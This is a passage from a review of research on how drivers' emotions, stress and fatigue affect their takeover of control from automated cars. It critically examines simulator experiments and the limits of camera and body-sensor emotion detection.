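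Too much arousal may also harm driving performance. *Examining the impacts of drivers' emotions on takeover readiness and performance* (Du, Ayoub and colleagues) reports that Cai and Lin (2011) mapped performance in a virtual driving task against valence and arousal, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Drivers performed best when valence was slightly positive (0.1 to 0.4) and arousal was near the middle of its scale (−0.3 to 0.4). If those values convert to the nine-point picture scale in the usual way, the best state is a 6 for valence and a 4, 5 or 6 for arousal, so the driver is mildly pleased and neither drowsy nor excited. Delighted, angry or miserable drivers would fall outside this range.

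An optimum in the middle creates a problem for experiments that compare only high with low arousal. Suppose drivers do best at an arousal of zero and equally badly at −0.6 and 0.6. High and low groups at those levels would then perform the same on average, and arousal would seem to make no difference. The comparison could also favour either group, depending on how far each was from the middle. This might explain some conflicting results. The exact limits of Cai and Lin's range, however, come from one virtual task and may not apply to others.

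### Risks the driver will accept

Emotion can also change what a driver is willing to do. Abdu, Shinar and Meiran (2012) tested 15 drivers in a simulator and found that angry drivers drove faster and crossed more yellow lights. Roidl, Siebert and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing a multivariate model for predicting driving performance*, induced emotion with short film clips in one study and with provoking traffic situations in another. In both studies, very angry participants drove faster and with greater acceleration, both along the road and sideways. The film result is relevant to automated cars because their drivers may well be watching films. Highly motivated male drivers drove this way whatever their emotional state, so speed and strong acceleration may sometimes reflect a driver's habits rather than anger.

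This predicts takeovers of poorer quality, with harsher steering and braking, smaller gaps accepted when changing lanes, and perhaps no mirror check. Takeover time could be shorter, since a driver who skips checks can act sooner.

*Driving Anger, Aberrant Driving Behaviors, and Road Crash Risk* supports this explanation with a statistical model in which drivers' errors and violations accounted for the whole link between anger and crash risk. If that is right, an angry person in a self-driving car adds little risk until they take the wheel, because they can't speed or tailgate before then. But this kind of model assumes, rather than proves, that anger causes bad driving and bad driving causes crashes.

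Drivers may not know that they are angry. *Am I Really Angry?* (2023), a simulator study with 30 participants, reports that the mildly angry group did not recognise their anger but still drove too fast. A questionnaire after a takeover could miss drivers like these.

### From manual driving to a takeover

Drivers in the manual driving experiments had to notice the hazard without help, whereas in a Level 3 takeover an alarm prompts the driver to look up. Du and colleagues argue that drivers can respond to the alarm almost by reflex, so high arousal should give them less of a speed advantage, or none. A loud alarm may also rouse everyone somewhat, which would narrow the difference in arousal between calm and excited drivers. The delay caused by sadness should likewise shrink or disappear if sad drivers react slowly mainly because they are slow to notice things.

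The alarm helps much less with the next step. A manual driver who meets a hazard already has their hands on the wheel and some idea of what is in the next lane. A driver taking over has neither and must build up a picture of the traffic in a few seconds. An emotion that narrows attention could therefore do more harm in a takeover than in manual driving, even if it doesn't affect how soon the driver acts. Du and colleagues therefore expected positive emotion to still benefit takeover quality under automation, and experiments that induce an emotion before a takeover have since tested this.

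Manual drivers can also compensate for their state before anything goes wrong, for example by slowing down or leaving a bigger gap. This may be how some distracted or angry drivers avoid collisions despite reacting late. In an automated car, the system has already chosen the speed and the gap when the driver is asked to take over. A delay that is harmless in manual driving might then cause a crash. On the other hand, the driver's anger will not have made the car speed before the takeover request.

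At Level 2, the driver may get no warning and has to spot the problem while supervising the car. In that respect the task is closer to manual driving, so the findings about noticing hazards probably apply better to a sad or excited driver at Level 2 than at Level 3.

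## Simulator experiments that induce emotion before a takeover

Researchers test these predictions by putting people into a particular mood while a simulated car drives itself, then asking them to take over. According to Wang and colleagues, Du and colleagues ran the first such experiment, in which students watched film clips and had four seconds to avoid a hazard.

### Film clips and smooth takeovers

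Each student took over four times, once for each mood the clips were meant to induce: anger, sadness, happiness and calm. The anger clips, from *Schindler's List* and *Cry Freedom*, showed people being shot. The happy clips came from *Bruce Almighty* and *Big Fish*, and the calm ones showed city scenes, trees and flowers. Students watched two four-minute clips for the same mood, and the takeover request came near the end. The order of the moods varied between students so that practice would not improve takeovers in one mood more than in another.

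The researchers dropped one student who had not followed instructions and analysed the other 31. They grouped the takeovers by the feelings students reported rather than the emotion each film was meant to induce. If a student felt low rather than angry after *Cry Freedom*, for example, the takeover would be classed as unpleasant and subdued. The table gives each group's average and standard error. The true average is probably within about two standard errors of the one shown.

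| Mood | Takeover time (s) | Maximum resulting acceleration (m/s²) | Maximum resulting jerk (m/s³) | Minimum time to collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant, subdued | 1.88 ± 0.09 | 6.56 ± 0.75 | 113 ± 18 | 0.98 ± 0.15 |
| Unpleasant, excited | 1.69 ± 0.07 | 6.14 ± 0.81 | 115 ± 21 | 0.77 ± 0.15 |
| Pleasant, subdued | 1.79 ± 0.07 | 5.85 ± 0.62 | 94 ± 17 | 0.72 ± 0.12 |
| Pleasant, excited | 1.88 ± 0.16 | 3.95 ± 0.79 | 42 ± 16 | 0.67 ± 0.15 |

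Takeover time barely changed with emotional valence (p = .84) or arousal (p = .57). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if emotion had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below .05.

The table can also be used to estimate roughly how large an effect the experiment could have missed. Excited drivers were 0.05 seconds faster than subdued ones on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.25 seconds faster to 0.15 seconds slower. The interval for valence is just as narrow. These intervals treat the four averages as independent, although the same students contributed to all of them. An effect of more than a second, like the one from holding a device, is therefore very unlikely in these conditions, but an effect of a fifth of a second is possible.

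Drivers in pleasant moods handled the car more smoothly. Maximum acceleration averaged 4.9 m/s² across the two pleasant groups and 6.35 m/s² across the two unpleasant ones (p = .04). Maximum jerk averaged 68 m/s³ and 114 m/s³, respectively (p = .01). The minimum time to collision did not differ significantly (p = .28).

Most of the difference comes from the pleasant, excited drivers, who had much lower acceleration and jerk than everyone else. The calm drivers differed from the unpleasant, subdued ones by less than the margin of error, so a calming film may do little. Du and colleagues tested whether the benefit of a pleasant mood depended on arousal and found no significant evidence that it did, but detecting such a dependence takes more data than comparing pleasant and unpleasant moods. To their surprise, excited drivers as a whole also tended to have lower acceleration (p = .08), largely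 because of the pleasant, excited group.

### How well the result holds up

The experiment tested four outcome measures, which raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the usual threshold of .05 by the number of tests, which gives .0125. Neither acceleration nor jerk meets this stricter threshold. The p-value for acceleration is .04. The p-value for jerk is given as .01, but that figure is rounded, and the test statistic, F(1, 55) = 6.47, gives a p-value of about .014.

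The correction is strict here because acceleration and jerk are closely related and Du and colleagues had predicted the direction of the effect. If the correction covers only the three measures of takeover quality, the threshold rises to .0167 and the effect on jerk is significant. The finding needs to be replicated because it depends on how the correction is applied.

Du and colleagues also expected pleasant moods to lower collision risk, but minimum time to collision did not improve. They suggest this was because drivers in unpleasant moods braked abruptly to avoid a collision.

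Suppose two drivers approach stationary roadworks at 35 mph, the experiment's speed limit, and both act 1.8 seconds after the takeover request, with 2.2 seconds left before a collision. One steers out without braking and leaves the lane 1.5 seconds later, when the time to collision has fallen to 0.7 seconds. The other brakes at 6 m/s² and stops about 14 metres short, and the time to collision never drops below 2.1 seconds. The driver who brakes may well score worse on acceleration and jerk, but with only four seconds' warning, this rougher response may be safer.

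The averages do differ in this direction, with a longer minimum time to collision after unpleasant moods. But leaving out the crashes could produce the same pattern. If all five crashes fell in one group of 30 takeovers, counting them as zero would cut that group's average from 0.98 seconds to 0.82. The paper does not report which moods the crashes followed. The crashes may also have affected the acceleration and jerk figures, because after a crash the researchers kept measuring until the driver switched the automation back on, and a longer recording is more likely to include a high peak.

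A more serious problem is that students rated their mood after each takeover, and the study used those ratings to group the takeovers. If students who had just swerved wildly remembered the film as more unpleasant than it was, unpleasant moods would be linked to rough driving even if the films had no effect.

Takeover requests seem to affect how drivers feel. Hajian, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving*, filmed 23 older drivers, five of them with cognitive impairment, and used software to estimate valence and arousal from their faces. Both estimates changed significantly when a request came. They also describe an experiment by Du's team, with 102 students, in which shorter warnings were associated with more negative emotion. Grouping takeovers by the film students watched, rather than by their emotion ratings,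 would avoid sorting them by feelings the request itself may have caused, but it would include students whom the film had not affected.

An earlier, preliminary report by Du and colleagues compared the four intended emotions in 24 participants. Calm drivers did best, with the lowest acceleration and jerk and the longest minimum time to collision. They also had the highest takeover readiness, while angry drivers had the lowest and drove most aggressively. The later paper used the same design, and its participants may overlap with these 24. The preliminary report covered only braking and speeding up, whereas the later paper added sideways movement, which may explain part of the difference in results. Even so, calm drivers had the longest minimum time to collision in the preliminary report and the second shortest in the later paper. In both analyses, angry drivers were rougher than drivers in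 a good mood, but the good mood with the best results differed.

The stationary desktop simulator also limits how well the measurements apply to real cars. A jerk of 115 m/s³ would produce an acceleration of 6 m/s² in about a twentieth of a second, faster than a real car's brakes usually respond. The students could not feel the car lurch, so they had less reason to be gentle. The differences between moods might still carry over to a real car, but the absolute values probably would not.

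### Angry drivers

*Effects of Anger and Display Urgency on Takeover Performance in Semi-automated Vehicles* (Sanghavi, Zhang and Jeon, 2020) compared angry drivers with neutral ones and varied the sound of the takeover request. According to Sanghavi's thesis, *Exploring the Influence of Anger on Takeover Performance in Semi-automated Vehicles* (2020), the 36 participants drove on a three-lane highway in a motion simulator and played an online game on a tablet between takeovers.

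Angry and neutral drivers took over equally quickly. Once in control, the angry drivers drove faster, took longer to change lanes and turned the wheel less. Sanghavi interprets this to mean that neutral drivers began the lane change earlier and so made it more safely.

The higher speed is a clear warning sign, and it matches what angry people do in manual driving. The steering result is harder to judge because the smaller wheel angles may follow from the speed alone. The sideways acceleration from a given turn of the wheel rises roughly with the square of the speed, so a driver going 10 percent faster needs about 17 percent less steering for the same acceleration. Sanghavi's team counted less steering as a sign of risk, but a gradual lane change with little steering would tend to score well on Du's measures, where lower acceleration and jerk count as better quality.

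Drivers did take over faster when the warning sound was higher in pitch or repeated more often. *Assertive takeover requests*, a 2023 simulator study, reports a similar benefit from a more insistent signal, though drivers also braked harder. It found no other differences in driving or stress, which suggests that an urgent alarm does not necessarily upset the driver. Changing the sound therefore looks more promising than changing the driver's mood as a way to speed up takeovers.

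The team's later paper on the same drivers, *Exploring the Influence of Driver Affective State and Auditory Display Urgency* (2023), adds a mathematical model of the response. The model, QN-MHP (queueing network–model human processor), represents the mind as a network of processing stations for perception, thought and movement. The takeover sound enters at the stations for hearing, and each station takes some time to process the information before it reaches the hands and feet. If a station is busy, perhaps with the game, the information waits in a queue. The predicted response time is the sum of the processing and waiting times.

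The predictions explained about half of the variation in the measured times (R² = 0.505). At best, this makes the typical error about 30 percent smaller than if the model always predicted the average. The version in Sanghavi's thesis had a correlation of 0.69 with the measured times (R² of about 0.475). Since anger had made no difference to takeover time, much of the model's accuracy probably comes from the differences between the sounds. The model is therefore a test of how people respond to an alarm more than of how emotion changes that response.

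*Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (Zieger, Dong and colleagues, 2023) also found no effect of anger on takeover time. The study's 48 students spent 12 minutes writing about a happy experience, an infuriating one, or what they had done the day before. They then rode in a simulated Level 3 car with a small humanoid robot beside them, which explained problems and suggested when to take over, though the takeovers were optional.

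The averages were 3.63 seconds for angry drivers, 3.55 for happy ones and 3.39 for neutral ones (p = .92). But with only about 15 drivers in each group and a standard deviation of about 1.8 seconds, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of up to a second.

Neither the benefit Du found from pleasant moods nor the effect Sanghavi found on speed appeared. Happy drivers had the highest maximum jerk of the three groups, though the difference could easily be due to chance, and angry drivers drove slightly slower than neutral ones. Emotion and the reliability of the robot's information seemed to interact in their effect on average jerk (p = .02). But the researchers tested 14 takeover measures. If these were independent and emotion affected none of them, the chance of at least one result with p < .05 would still be about 51 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

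Zieger and colleagues also paused the drive and asked students what they could see, what was happening and what would happen next. Happy students answered 52 percent correctly, compared with 72 percent for angry students and 71 percent for neutral ones. The broaden-and-build theory predicts the opposite, that happy drivers take in more of the road. The result is also puzzling because the writing task had not made the happy group significantly happier. Their average rating rose only from 3.93 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale. Each student was in only one emotion group, so the happy group may have contained less observant people.

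### Taxi drivers who responded late

The taxi-driver experiment is the clearest evidence that emotion can delay a takeover. *Exploring driving anger-caused impairment of takeover performance among professional taxi drivers* (Pan, Payre and colleagues, 2024) compared angry and calm groups among 47 professionals in a simulated car with partial automation. Every driver faced three kinds of takeover: those the car requested, those that were necessary but that drivers had to recognize without a request, and those that were optional.

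In both kinds of compulsory takeover, angry drivers took longer to respond and then wandered more within the lane. Their eyes covered less of the road from side to side and took longer to jump to a new point. Hazards also caused a smaller rise in their skin conductance, which increases suddenly when an alarmed person sweats. Together these measurements suggest that the angry drivers were slow to notice danger or to recognise it as danger. The angry drivers in Techer's study were similarly slow to react to pedestrians, though they still avoided collisions.

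When the takeover was optional, the angry taxi drivers were more likely to switch the automation off. They then accelerated or steered more sharply and refused to give way to other road users. Automation does not necessarily prevent angry people from driving aggressively, because they can take control at any time.

*Effect of situational factors known to elicit anger on the willingness to take over the driving activity* supports this with a survey of 313 people, who imagined being in a highly automated car in various situations. They were more willing to take over when the traffic situation interfered with the goal of their trip, and emotions, especially anger, appeared to influence the decision. Imagined choices are weaker evidence than behaviour, but these are consistent with the taxi drivers' actions. Experiments in which every takeover follows a request cannot detect this effect of anger,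 which may be one of its more dangerous effects.

### Why the anger studies disagree about time

Pan and colleagues found that anger delayed takeovers even when an alarm prompted them. If the alarm made up for slowness to notice a hazard, anger should delay only the takeovers that drivers must start themselves. But an alarm can signal a hazard without necessarily showing where it is, so a driver whose gaze has narrowed could hear the alarm promptly and still be late in finding the hazard.

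All participants in Sanghavi's experiment had to stop playing a game on a tablet before they could drive. People differ in how long that takes, which may have hidden a small effect of anger. If the 36 drivers were split into equal groups and individual takeover times had a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, as in several other experiments, the group averages would have to differ by about 0.8 seconds for the difference to be statistically significant. Repeated takeovers by each driver would lower that figure somewhat. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not rule out a delay of a few tenths of a second, which may be all that anger causes.

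The comparison groups also differed, since Sanghavi's team compared anger with a neutral state and Pan's team compared it with calm. If calm drivers take over better than neutral ones, Pan's team would find a larger gap even if anger impaired drivers equally in both experiments. Du's preliminary finding that calm drivers were the most ready makes this plausible, though no experiment in this section compares all three states directly.

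The anger itself may have differed too. In Zieger's experiment, the average anger rating on a seven-point scale rose from 1.06 to 3.13 after the writing task and fell to 1.44 by the end of the drives, so drivers were mildly angry at first and barely angry later. Pan and colleagues use the term "driving anger", which normally means anger provoked by traffic. Such anger could be stronger and last longer, and would give drivers a reason to fix their eyes on whoever had provoked them.

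The eye movements fit this explanation. In Pan's experiment, the drivers who responded late also looked at a narrower part of the road, while Sanghavi's angry drivers glanced around much as the neutral ones did and took over just as quickly. Perhaps only anger strong enough to narrow the gaze delays a takeover, but with just two experiments, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

The drivers' profession explains less. Schnebelen's team found that people who drive a lot were better at avoiding collisions, so taxi drivers might cope with anger better than other people, not worse. However, their experience may have made their responses more consistent, which would make a small delay easier to detect.

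The most convincing test would use simulated traffic to make drivers angry, measure their anger just before the takeover request, and compare them with calm and neutral drivers. Half of each group could be playing a tablet game when the request comes, and the other half watching the road.

### Stress and emotional instability

Anger and stress are both unpleasant, high-arousal states. But in *Acute stress and takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, a University of Nottingham thesis from July 2026, Liu found that stressed drivers behave differently from angry ones. Liu put 30 people under no, low or high stress while a simulated Level 3 car drove them on a highway and on urban roads. Their scores on an anxiety questionnaire confirmed that the three levels felt different. Liu also used their pulse and skin conductance to train a program to detect stress.

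High stress made drivers worse at keeping their lane after the takeover, both on the highway and in town. On the highway, stressed drivers also drove more conservatively, whereas Sanghavi's angry drivers sped up. A monitoring system that reported only "unpleasant and excited" would group stressed and angry drivers together, although an angry driver might need a reminder to slow down and a stressed driver might need help staying in the lane.

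The experiment is also unusual in comparing more than two levels of arousal. Liu reports harm at the high level, which fits the idea that arousal becomes harmful only beyond a moderate amount. This might help explain why excitement did no harm in Du's experiment, since watching a lively comedy is probably less arousing than acute stress.

Stress might also make drivers unwilling to take control. Monash University's *Handover and emotion* describes a planned doctoral project that would examine whether anxious drivers delay or resist a handover and whether bored drivers take longer to understand the traffic.

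The same event can upset one driver much more than another. *Differences in driver takeover performance and physiological responses in conditionally automated driving* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2024) studied emotional instability, a lasting tendency to react strongly, and measured it with personality questionnaires. The 42 drivers watched film clips that induced negative emotion and then took over in a simulator. According to Hajian and colleagues, the drivers were students and also took over in a neutral state.

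The less stable drivers felt worse and more agitated. They also had poorer sideways control, moving across the road faster, with greater sideways acceleration and larger turning angles. Heart rate and brain activity before the takeover request also varied with instability, so some of the difference between drivers existed before they took control.

Because researchers cannot assign personality as they can assign a film, this result does not show that instability caused the rough steering. Unstable drivers might also have less driving experience, for example. The result does suggest that the film, or even the emotion it usually produces, is a poor guide to how a particular driver will respond. The steering measures are also unsettled. Huang's team treated large steering movements as a sign of poor control, while Sanghavi's team treated small ones as a sign of risk. Either can be right, depending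 on when the driver starts to steer and how fast the car is going, but a table that listed both as "worse steering" would hide the fact that one refers to larger movements and the other to smaller ones.

### A comparison with fatigue

Fatigue is a useful comparison because, like emotion, it changes the driver's state without occupying their hands. For *Understanding the role of driver fatigue in takeover performance*, another Nottingham thesis from July 2026, Zhao had people sit through a monotonous 40-minute Level 3 drive. A thermal camera measured their facial temperature, including at the forehead and the tip of the nose, and a contactless radar sensor measured their breathing and heartbeat. A small neural network turned these signals into a continuous fatigue score. For drivers who were not in the training data, the score had a correlation of about 0.79 with observers' ratings of fatigue.

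Higher fatigue scores were associated with rougher driving after a takeover request (a correlation of about 0.49), while reaction time changed comparatively little. The scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in roughness (0.49² ≈ 0.24). This is a sizeable link for a driver's state, but predictions based on the scores would still be wrong for many individual drivers.

Zhao also found only a weak link between how tired individual drivers felt and how drowsy they looked to observers. Similarly, the mildly angry drivers in *Am I Really Angry?* did not realise they were angry. A car that asked drivers how they felt before handing over control could therefore miss both tired and angry drivers.

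### Speed against control

| Study | Drivers and comparison | Effect on takeover time | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 31 students; four moods from films | No significant effect | Lower acceleration and jerk in pleasant moods |
| Sanghavi and colleagues | 36 drivers; angry or neutral | No significant effect | Angry drivers faster, with slower lane changes and less steering |
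| Zieger and colleagues | 48 students; angry, happy or neutral | No significant effect | No overall effect of emotion |
| Pan and colleagues | 47 taxi drivers; angry or calm | Longer when angry, if the takeover was compulsory | Angry drivers less steady in the lane, and more aggressive when the takeover was optional |
| Liu | 30 drivers; no, low or high stress | No effect reported | Worse lane-keeping under high stress |
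| Huang and colleagues | 42 drivers; differing emotional instability | No effect reported | Poorer sideways control in less stable drivers |
| Zhao | Drivers with differing fatigue scores | Comparatively little effect | Rougher driving when more fatigued |

The table suggests that a driver's state affects the quality of a takeover more than its speed, but some of this pattern may come from the number of measures used. A typical experiment has one measure of takeover time and many of quality. If a driver's state had no real effect, the single measure of time would have a 5 percent chance of looking significant, while ten independent measures of quality would have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one significant result.

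The evidence is stronger where separate experiments found the same problem. Pan's angry taxi drivers and Liu's stressed drivers had trouble holding their lane, and Huang's less stable drivers had poorer sideways control. Because the experiments tested different people in different states, a shared fluke is less likely. The evidence that pleasant moods help is weaker. Du's experiment found a benefit, mostly in one group of takeovers, but Zieger's experiment did not replicate it.

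Emotion usually seems to affect takeover time less than what the driver is holding or how the alarm sounds. Anger seems to delay takeover under some conditions. This delay occurred in professional drivers who were supposed to be watching the road, so it may be more of a problem in Level 2 cars than the experiments with students suggest.

None of these experiments shows that emotion changes how many takeovers end in a crash, and all were too small to show it. About 4 percent of the takeovers in Du's experiment ended in a crash. An experiment would need roughly 550 takeovers in one mood and another 550 for comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Du and colleagues had at most 124 takeovers to analyse, spread over four moods.

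## What a camera or body sensor can tell about a driver's emotion

Most takeover experiments measured emotion with questionnaires, which drivers would not fill in before every takeover request. A car that adjusted its warnings for an angry or stressed driver would need a camera or a body sensor instead. These can measure a face or a pulse fairly well, but inferring emotion from those measurements is much harder.

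### From image to emotion

The process starts with a video camera pointed at the driver. A colour camera needs visible light, but an infrared camera can work in the dark with a lamp whose light the driver can't see. Hajian and colleagues filmed older drivers in a simulator with an ordinary action camera and had to leave out all their night-time video.

Software then finds the face in each frame. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) used a program that also marks the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. The program rotates and scales the face until these points sit in standard positions, then passes on a 112-by-112-pixel image.

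With more landmarks, software can measure parts of the face directly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InCarEmo*, a collection of in-car video, use six points around the eye to detect fatigue:

eye openness = (first height + second height) ÷ (2 × width)

A camera can measure how open an eye is by adding the eye's height at two points and dividing by twice its width. An eye 30 pixels wide and 9 pixels high at both points scores 18 ÷ 60 = 0.3. If the lids close to 2 pixels, the score falls to 0.07. The share of frames with a low score indicates drowsiness because eyes close as people fall asleep, but no single distance on the face indicates anger in the same way.

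Emotion researchers describe facial expressions by the muscle movements that make them up. The Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, divides these movements into numbered action units. Unit 4 lowers the brows, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Units 6 and 12 together make the smile that people usually consider genuine.

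*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that software agreed with expert coders more than 90 percent of the time on posed, well-lit faces seen from the front. In a 2017 competition using less controlled pictures, accuracy was below 83 percent and the F1 score was below 0.65.

The last step is to estimate emotion from the face. Some systems do this from action units, but van Elburg's and Hajian's teams used neural networks that work directly from the image. Van Elburg's network scores each frame for six emotions and a neutral expression. Hajian's estimates valence and arousal, each between −1 and 1, sixteen times a second.

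### What the model learns to match

A network learns from labeled examples, and the label depends on how the researchers assign it. Suppose a driver watches a film scene meant to cause anger but feels sad, and frowns because the sun is in her eyes. The label is "angry" if it is based on the film's intended effect and "sad" if it is based on her own report. An observer who sees only her face might also choose "angry" because of the frown. A model can therefore match labels from one source well and labels from another badly.

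Many face models are trained on observers' judgements of emotion. In its developers' test on almost 30,000 internet pictures labelled by 40 people, van Elburg's network matched 75.6 percent of the labels. It had been trained on a different collection. The score measures agreement with strangers' judgements of a photograph, which may not match what the person felt.

Yang and colleagues trained 25 people to act out emotions in scripted conversations in parked cars, and three experts checked each clip. The experts agreed closely (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the team had re-recorded any clip whose expression did not fit the intended emotion. These clips therefore give a model few examples of the ambiguous faces that real drivers make.

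Gül, Singh and Naik (2026), in *MultiMental-IAS*, labelled each recording with the state they had tried to induce. Before the "stressed" drives, participants climbed stairs and listened to stressful music. A model that recognises stress from their pulses may partly be detecting physical exertion from the climb.

Self-report seems closer to what researchers want to measure, but drivers can be angry without realising it. Barrett and colleagues argue that every available measure of emotion depends on somebody's judgement. The reported accuracy of an emotion model is therefore its agreement with that judgement.

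### Do faces show what people feel?

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the common belief that facial expressions reliably match emotions, such as scowling when angry or smiling when happy. They cite a pooled analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected expression appeared in only 22 percent of emotional episodes on average. The strength of the expression correlated with the measured emotion at 0.31, so it accounted for about a tenth of the variation (0.31² ≈ 0.10). In an earlier version of the analysis, the expected expression of fear appeared no more often than it would by chance.

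A camera would therefore miss most anger, and it would also raise false alarms, because people scowl when they are confused or concentrating. Few studies report how often people scowl when they aren't angry. Suppose a driver is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 22 percent of those, or 11 moments. If the driver also scowls in just 5 percent of the other 950 moments, that adds about 48 scowls. The driver would then be angry in only 11 of the 59 scowls, or 19 percent.

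People produce the expected facial expressions far more consistently when researchers ask them to pose than when they feel the emotion, which is a problem for models trained on posed expressions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, and found that even they produced moderately reliable and specific expressions only for fear, happiness and surprise.

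Other researchers reply that still pictures of stock expressions are a poor test. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, argue that an expression develops as a person evaluates an event, and that particular evaluations produce particular movements. If so, a program that scores each frame separately would lose the information in the order of the movements. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, add that expression involves the whole body and depends on the setting.

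Faces may also convey more information than six stock expressions can capture. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used neural networks to analyse 45,231 videos of people's reactions and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. This is good evidence that faces carry some information about feelings, but a pattern across thousands of videos can still be too weak to identify what one driver feels at one moment.

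Both sides accept that context matters, and a car has information about traffic, speed and light. Gül and colleagues added traffic density, the height of the sun, ambient light and snow to a model based on the car's movements. This raised its accuracy from 40.8 to 54.0 percent on drivers whose data had not been used to train it. But 28 of the 30 "drowsy" drives took place at night, so darkness alone was nearly enough to identify them. A system that labelled everyone in a traffic jam angry would also be right sometimes, without detecting anything about the driver.

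Comparing a driver's face with its own usual appearance seems more promising. Some people look slightly cross when they feel nothing in particular, and a personal baseline should keep the system from classifying that look as anger. But the car would need recordings of the driver in a neutral state, and somebody would have to establish that the state was neutral.

### Faces in a self-driving car

A driver alone in a car may have little reason to show emotion. Barrett and colleagues describe a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match. Only eight produced the supposedly genuine smile, all of them while interacting with other people.

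Van Elburg and colleagues studied facial reactions during automated driving. Thirty-two people rode in a moving simulator as the car took a corner and braked at a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian crossing. They turned a knob throughout to report how comfortable they felt. Comfort fell most when the car drove briskly and a pedestrian crossed, so the researchers looked for facial reactions in that condition.

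The researchers could analyse the faces of 24 people, 15 of whom kept a neutral expression throughout. Eight of the other nine looked happy, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, possibly out of relief. Four showed surprise, and fear was never the dominant expression. The researchers also watched the videos themselves and found no visible reactions that the software had missed. Better software would probably not have helped much, because most of the faces showed nothing to detect.

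The participants knew they were in no danger and never had to take control, so a real emergency might produce stronger expressions. But a system that can detect fear only in an emergency would be of little use for planning the takeover.

Van Elburg's team also excluded some participants because their glasses, skin tone or habit of looking down caused the software to fail. Looking down is a particular problem in a Level 3 car, where a driver reading a tablet hides much of their face just before a takeover. Failures linked to skin tone would also make a system less dependable for some drivers than for others.

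Camera accuracy can drop even on tasks simpler than recognizing emotion. *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* (Wu, Nartey and colleagues, 2026), a review of 85 studies, describes an infrared system that estimated which area the driver was looking at. Its accuracy ranged from 73.1 to 83.1 percent, depending on the time of day and whether the driver wore glasses.

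### Older drivers during a takeover request

Hajian and colleagues used a camera to track drivers' emotions during takeovers. They compared 18 cognitively healthy drivers aged 65 or over with five who had mild cognitive impairment or very mild dementia. Each driver received takeover requests on straight and curved roads at 50 and 100 km/h. The table shows the average scores before and during the request.

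| Road | Healthy: valence | Healthy: arousal | Impaired: valence | Impaired: arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, straight | −0.22 to −0.16 | 0.16 to 0.12 | −0.11 to −0.14 | 0.15 to 0.12 |
| 50 km/h, curved | −0.23 to −0.18 | 0.14 to 0.17 | −0.13 to −0.04 | 0.16 to 0.11 |
| 100 km/h, straight | −0.21 to −0.26 | 0.15 to 0.17 | −0.08 to −0.07 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| 100 km/h, curved | −0.24 to −0.22 | 0.15 to 0.17 | −0.10 to −0.24 | 0.14 to 0.14 |

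In the healthy group, arousal rose slightly in every condition except the easiest. In the impaired group, it fell on both slower roads and did not change on the fast curve, the most demanding condition. The researchers suggest that these drivers may not have grasped how difficult the situation was.

Most of the changes are tiny on a scale from −1 to 1, yet nearly all the reported p-values are below .001. With one comparison from each of the five drivers, the lowest p-value the study's Wilcoxon signed-rank test could give is 2 ÷ 2⁵ = .0625, when all five change in the same direction. The analysis must have counted many moments from the same face as separate observations, which makes chance differences look far more certain than they are.

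The scores may not reflect feelings, either. Dementia can make a face less expressive, and developers often train this kind of software on younger people. The healthy drivers' valence of about −0.2 before the request could mean that they were mildly displeased or that the software scores an older resting face as unhappy. Drivers also tend to move their heads when an alarm sounds, and the new angle alone might change the score. The study did not test whether the scores predicted how well drivers took over.

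### Sweat, pulse and stress

Body sensors avoid some of these problems, since a driver who keeps a straight face still can't consciously control the sweat glands. A pair of electrodes can measure skin conductance, and optical sensors detect the pulse from blood flow under the skin.

Liu trained three kinds of classifier on both signals from the 30 drivers in the Nottingham stress experiment. The best, which used XGBoost, was 88.0 percent accurate in a leave-one-driver-out test. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.896, which means it would score a random stressed sample higher than a random unstressed one about 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The most useful measurements were how much the heart rate varied and the general level of skin conductance.

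Many stress studies use a resting person as the baseline. Liu used automated driving without added stress, which is a better choice because a classifier with a resting baseline could succeed just by detecting that someone was in the simulator. But if each driver's signals have to be compared with their own calm signals, a car would need to record a calm trip before it could detect stress in a new owner.

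The 88.0 percent accuracy also has to be judged against the mix of samples. If the low-stress and high-stress drives formed one class and all three conditions supplied equal amounts of data, always guessing that class would be right 67 percent of the time. The result would still be well above that, and it comes from drivers the classifier had not seen, so it is one of the more encouraging results in this field.

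But a sensor can detect stress without identifying the driver's emotion. Van Elburg and colleagues note that skin conductance responds in much the same way to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and mental workload. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily pattern that reliably identifies any emotion. In anger, for example, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. These signals show arousal better than valence. In Du's film experiment, valence was linked to rough driving and arousal was not, so a sensor that could not distinguish delight from fury would miss the relevant difference.

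Combining sensors may help. *Combining Facial Videos and Biosignals for Stress Estimation During Driving* (2026) predicted stress significantly better when it added heart rate, breathing and sweat around the nose to infrared video of the face. Facial movement might supply some of the missing information about valence, although a relieved or nervous smile would still be misleading.

### New drivers and real roads

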